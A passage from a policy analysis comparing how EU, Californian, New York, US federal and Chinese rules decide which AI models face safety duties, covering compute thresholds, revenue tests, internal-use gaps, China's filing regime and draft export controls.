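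Civil penalties reach $1 million per violation, but they apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. Because of the revenue test, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing could train a model well above 10^26 and face the basic reporting duties without the risk of fines for violating them. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to what the company's model can do. The exemption could cover a well-funded newcomer when its safety practices are least developed.

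#### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal models, but only for large developers. Their frameworks must cover the internal use of frontier models and the security of unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

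The public doesn't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the duty to publish a report on each model also begins only when the developer offers the model to somebody else. A company could use a powerful model for a year to speed up its own research without publishing anything about that model. The state would know roughly what risks the company saw, and would have to rely on the company's judgement of them.

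#### Who can change the number

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, and the Legislature must pass a new law to alter the 10^26 figure. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold by delegated act.

Under the statute, the department should prefer a definition that lets developers know early whether the law covers them, is simple to apply and can be verified by outsiders. Those are the main arguments for training compute, so the review's criteria tend to favour keeping it.

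### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The version lawmakers first passed covered developers based on the cost of computation. The final version uses SB 53's tests of 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers will have to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

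### Federal action without a compute threshold

The US executive branch has moved towards choosing which models to cover by what they can do. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models". Agencies would design classified tests, and the National Security Agency would use them to decide which models qualify, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government could then examine a model for up to 30 days before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

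Classified tests avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that an efficiently trained model can fall below it. But a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't check the agency's decision. These problems would be serious in a law with penalties but matter less in a voluntary scheme.

The government has also acted against particular models without a general threshold and without regard to their training compute. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both down for everyone. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the decision to Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks,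 although Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved US organisations.

The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, apply only to the companies that signed it, so the accord needs no threshold. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

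Congress has yet to settle on a trigger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would have the government evaluate frontier models and let it block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. None has passed, so any thresholds they contain are not yet in force. According to EY, another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, combines mandatory audits of frontier developers with a ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress enacted it in that form, the two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, could lose much of their force, and the 10^26 threshold might no longer apply.

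### Why 10^26 lasted, and what the tenfold gap changes

SB 53 repeats the 2023 order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" word for word. California had written the number into its own statute without tying it to the order, so the revocation in Washington had no legal effect on it. (The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, a difference that would matter if developers moved much of their training to whole-number arithmetic.)

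The 10^26 threshold was also easy to keep. No publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed the order, so it placed no immediate burden on existing models, and companies had two years to get used to measuring their training compute against it. By the time California adopted it, the largest developers were reaching that scale and most others were not. California had also lightened the duties attached to it. SB 1047 would have made developers of covered models meet safety standards, while SB 53 mostly makes them disclose what they do. A crude threshold is easier to defend when the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake only has to do some paperwork. This probably helps explain why Newsom could reject SB 1047 and then sign SB 53, although both used 10^26.

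The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's and well below the American one. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, and its developer would have had to use about 30 times as much compute to be covered by SB 53. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would make the two thresholds numerically equal.

The two laws would still differ in other ways. A developer can have duties in California for a model above 10^26 operations that it uses only for internal research or never offers in Europe, while the model's status under the AI Act is doubtful. Below the threshold, the EU has the advantage because California's officials lack the Commission's power to designate a model. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that matched the best models, SB 53 would not apply to it until the Legislature amended the law.

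## What triggers duties in China, and which models does each system catch?

China's main rules on generative AI set no threshold for compute, model size or revenue. Seven government agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the rules in English.

Article 2 applies the measures to any service that uses generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Supplying a model through a programming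 interface counts as providing a service, so a developer can't avoid the rules by letting someone else build the app.

Regulators deliberately exempted internal use. The first draft lacked the words "to the public", according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Regulators expected organisations to use generative AI widely, and treating in-house tools like public ones would have slowed adoption.

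### Where the public-opinion test comes from

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security used the test in Article 17 before ChatGPT existed, in November 2018 rules on security assessments for online services. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live-streaming and other listed services, plus any service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that can mobilise people to take specific action. A company must assess such a service before launch, and again if a large rise in users significantly changes its influence, though the rules don't define "large".

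Regulators reused the phrase in rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic media in 2023, according to *Overview of China's AI Regulation* by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at Han Kun. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces both sets of rules to the Communist Party's long-standing concern about what people create and share online. A training compute threshold would do little to address that concern, because a small model can write a rumour as well as a large one can.

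The CAC seems to apply the test to chatbots that answer one person at a time, although a narrow reading would leave them out because they give nobody a forum. The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) includes three services that run on users' phones among the latest additions to its register. A provider that wants to offer a general chatbot to the Chinese public will therefore probably have to file.

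### Filing and registration

In practice, "filing" works more like applying for a licence than sending in a form. The provider applies through the CAC's local office and submits its security assessment, and officials test the model before the national office adds the service to its list. Beijing's average processing time has fallen to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a report on a city government press conference.

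The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, infringement of privacy and inaccurate answers. Its main numerical tests are:

- **Training data:** reviewers check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers:** the provider puts at least 1,000 questions to the model from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
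- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

The limit on wrong refusals stops a provider from passing by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. The same pass marks apply to all models, from the smallest to the most capable. They are better suited to moderating everyday content than to preventing rare disasters, since a model that gave dangerous information about weapons once in a thousand answers could easily pass. The standard is formally voluntary (the "T" marks a recommended standard), but providers use it to prepare their filings.

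The provider of an app that calls a model already on the register follows a lighter procedure. It registers with the local CAC office, and the app must display the model's name and filing number.

By 31 October 2026, the CAC had recorded 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435, so registrations more than doubled in ten months. For comparison, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had about 5 to 15 providers in mind.

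### User numbers in the rules on AI companions

One newer set of Chinese rules has a numerical threshold based on users rather than training compute. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as virtual partners. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must assess safety and report to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

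Large companies reacted before the rules took effect. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that Doubao and Qwen would shut down user-built agents on 15 July, and Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature from Yuanbao on 30 June, according to *New Rules on Human-like AI Take Effect* (Song and Wen, 2026). Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Song and Wen that the main reasons were compliance costs and uncertainty about the risks. Xue also thought the definition vague, because people disagree about what counts as emotional interaction.

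Zhang (2026), in *From "Function Drift" to "Cost Pressure"*, questions whether a rule based on the type of service can work when a general chatbot can also foster emotional dependence. The rules exclude question-answering and work assistants that involve no sustained emotional interaction, but a user can start such a relationship with an assistant built for office work. A service trigger can thus become outdated as people find new uses for a product, much as a compute trigger does when training methods improve.

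### The 10^26 figure in China's draft export controls

China has now proposed a compute threshold too, though for exports. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, including 23 in AI. Rong (2026) gives the figures for large models in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*. A model's core technology would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

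- at least 10^26 floating-point operations of compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capabilities among the world's top ten.

The three conditions would catch different models. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The standard formula puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold, but the model would still meet the parameter condition. The ranking condition could cover a smaller, efficiently trained model. Its cutoff would change as the leading models improve, as would the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

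The draft would restrict transfers of technology but not public use. A Chinese company could still offer a restricted model to foreigners through an app, a website or a programming interface, a ministry spokesperson said in Xie and Huang (2026), *Ministry of Commerce Explains Revisions to the Export Catalogue*. Installing the model on servers abroad would normally require a licence. Models that developers have already published openly would be exempt, and future open releases would get automatic licences, according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). Rong expects the rules to have little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the global top ten, because its weights are already public.

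Public comment closed on 15 November, and the licensing rules will not bind anyone until the ministries adopt a final list. But under a temporary duty in the same announcement, companies must already register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad. Because the list contains the 10^26 figure, that figure already has some legal effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban"?* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) identifies Yuyuan Tantian as a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

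### Proposals for a domestic compute line

In China, compute thresholds are still only a proposal. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had "reached a certain threshold". The framework gives no figure for that threshold and has no legal force.

The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In July the state planning agency called for faster work on the law, according to Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). The best-known scholarly draft, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require permits for AI on a "negative list" of riskier uses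 and products. Officials could then choose what to list without committing to a compute threshold.

The existing rules are also easy to change. The ministries that issued the Interim Measures can amend them without the legislature, and a new edition of the standard could add tests for weapons or cyberattacks without changing what triggers the duties.

### Four models under three laws

The table shows how the rules apply to four examples. The large company in the third example is assumed to have revenue above $500 million and to be subject to California law.

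| Model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, offered as a public chatbot in China | No, because it isn't on the EU market | No, because about 3.3 × 10^24 operations is below 10^26 | Yes, assessment and filing, because the public can use it |
| A 5 × 10^25 model sold in all three markets | Yes, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 | No, because it is below 10^26 | Yes, assessment and filing |
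| A 2 × 10^26 model used only inside a large company | Disputed, because nobody outside the company receives it | Yes, because the safety framework must cover internal use | No, because Article 2 exempts internal use |
| A small public chatbot trained with 10^22 operations | Probably no duties as a general-purpose model, because it is below 10^23 | No, because it is below 10^26 | Yes, assessment and filing |

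No example triggers all three laws. A model above 10^26 that its developer sold in all three markets would do so.

If DeepSeek offered V3 in the EU, it would have the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider, and the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk under Annex XIII. China has less need for such a power because its filing requirement doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

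The second example is harder for a foreign company in China than the table suggests. If a service from abroad doesn't comply with Chinese rules, Article 20 of the Interim Measures directs the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

The most important gap in the Chinese system is that a developer could use an internal model for research, or to write the code for its successor, without filing anything with the CAC. China's ethics rules might still apply. In April 2026 ten government agencies issued trial measures on ethics review for AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. But ethics review relies mainly on institutions reviewing their own work, so the state may learn of a risky project late or not at all.

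The small chatbot, by contrast, would face more testing in China than in the EU. Even if it had only a billion parameters and were very poor at advanced science, its provider in China would have to prepare the question banks and wait for officials to test the model. In the EU, the provider would have some general duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, but nobody would have to assess the model for systemic risk.

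### What each government learns, and what it can stop

The European Commission should hear about a model first, sometimes before training starts. California doesn't require developers to announce training runs, so the state may first learn of a model from a large developer's quarterly summary of internal risks, or from the report that every frontier developer publishes at release. The CAC normally learns of a model at filing, when the model is trained and nearly ready to launch.

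The harms the rules address differ as much as their timing. The EU's systemic-risk duties and SB 53 both concern large-scale harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control is a central goal of China's three main sets of AI rules, although they also deal with discrimination, privacy and other harms. A model filed in China has therefore passed an official check, but mostly for different dangers from those covered by the EU and California rules. The draft export controls are closer to Western concerns about frontier AI. The ministry's spokesperson said one purpose was to prevent misuse of tools that generate malicious code and to keep AI under human control.

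China has the most control over public releases, because a provider that must file normally can't launch until the CAC accepts the filing. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model but doesn't approve it in advance. Under SB 53, California can only seek penalties, not block a release.

Chinese regulators also act after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, they dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree. That is over six times the combined number of filed services and registered apps in October. The count may include minor cases, but it suggests that many products reach the public without going through the system properly.

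### What a service trigger gains and loses

The case for China's approach is that people are harmed by the AI they can use. A service trigger needs no estimate of training compute, so disputes about synthetic data or distillation don't affect who has to file, and better training methods don't weaken it. It would have caught both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B if they had been public chatbots in China, while the EU's threshold treats them differently despite their similar ability.

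The argument against using public services as the trigger is that some of the worst dangers don't require one. Somebody could steal the model's weights, an employee could misuse the model, or it could cause damage while working inside the company. Open models are another difficulty, because the Interim Measures clearly apply to a company that runs one as a public chatbot, but less clearly to a developer who only publishes the weights. The trigger also burdens many small providers whose models could never cause a catastrophe.

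Compute triggers catch undeployed models better than service triggers do, at least if the law covers internal use as clearly as SB 53 does for large developers. They also spare small firms, but they miss efficient models trained with less compute than the threshold and ordinary models that millions of people rely on. A country could combine a compute threshold for dangers that arise during development with a service trigger for harms that depend on use. China's companion rules and the EU's criteria on reach each go a little way towards this.

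### Are the United States and China converging?

Some observers think the United States and China are moving closer together. In *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Li (2026) argued that both governments are tightening control over frontier AI. The two largest pieces of evidence appeared later, with the White House accord in September and China's draft export controls in October. A stronger version of the argument is that both governments now control models at the point of release, regardless of how their laws treat compute.

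The official texts support this only in part. Release matters in both countries, since China requires filing before a public launch and Executive Order 14409 provides for government examination of the most capable models before release. But the American scheme is voluntary, whereas China's procedure is compulsory, covers over a thousand services and focuses mainly on content. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, likewise contrasts China's practice of adapting rules in advance with the US federal government's reliance on voluntary commitments and later lawsuits.

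Chinese and American export controls look more alike as written. China's draft uses the same 10^26 figure as the American diffusion rule and, like that rule, makes allowances for published models. But the United States formally rescinded its rule a month after China proposed its own. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 at all, whereas China's draft would let foreigners use restricted models online and control only the transfer of the technology.

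The two governments are therefore both willing to intervene around the time a model is released, and both want to keep their best technology from rivals. They still differ on which models to examine, what to look for, and whether a developer may refuse. The bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models would narrow that last difference if they became law.
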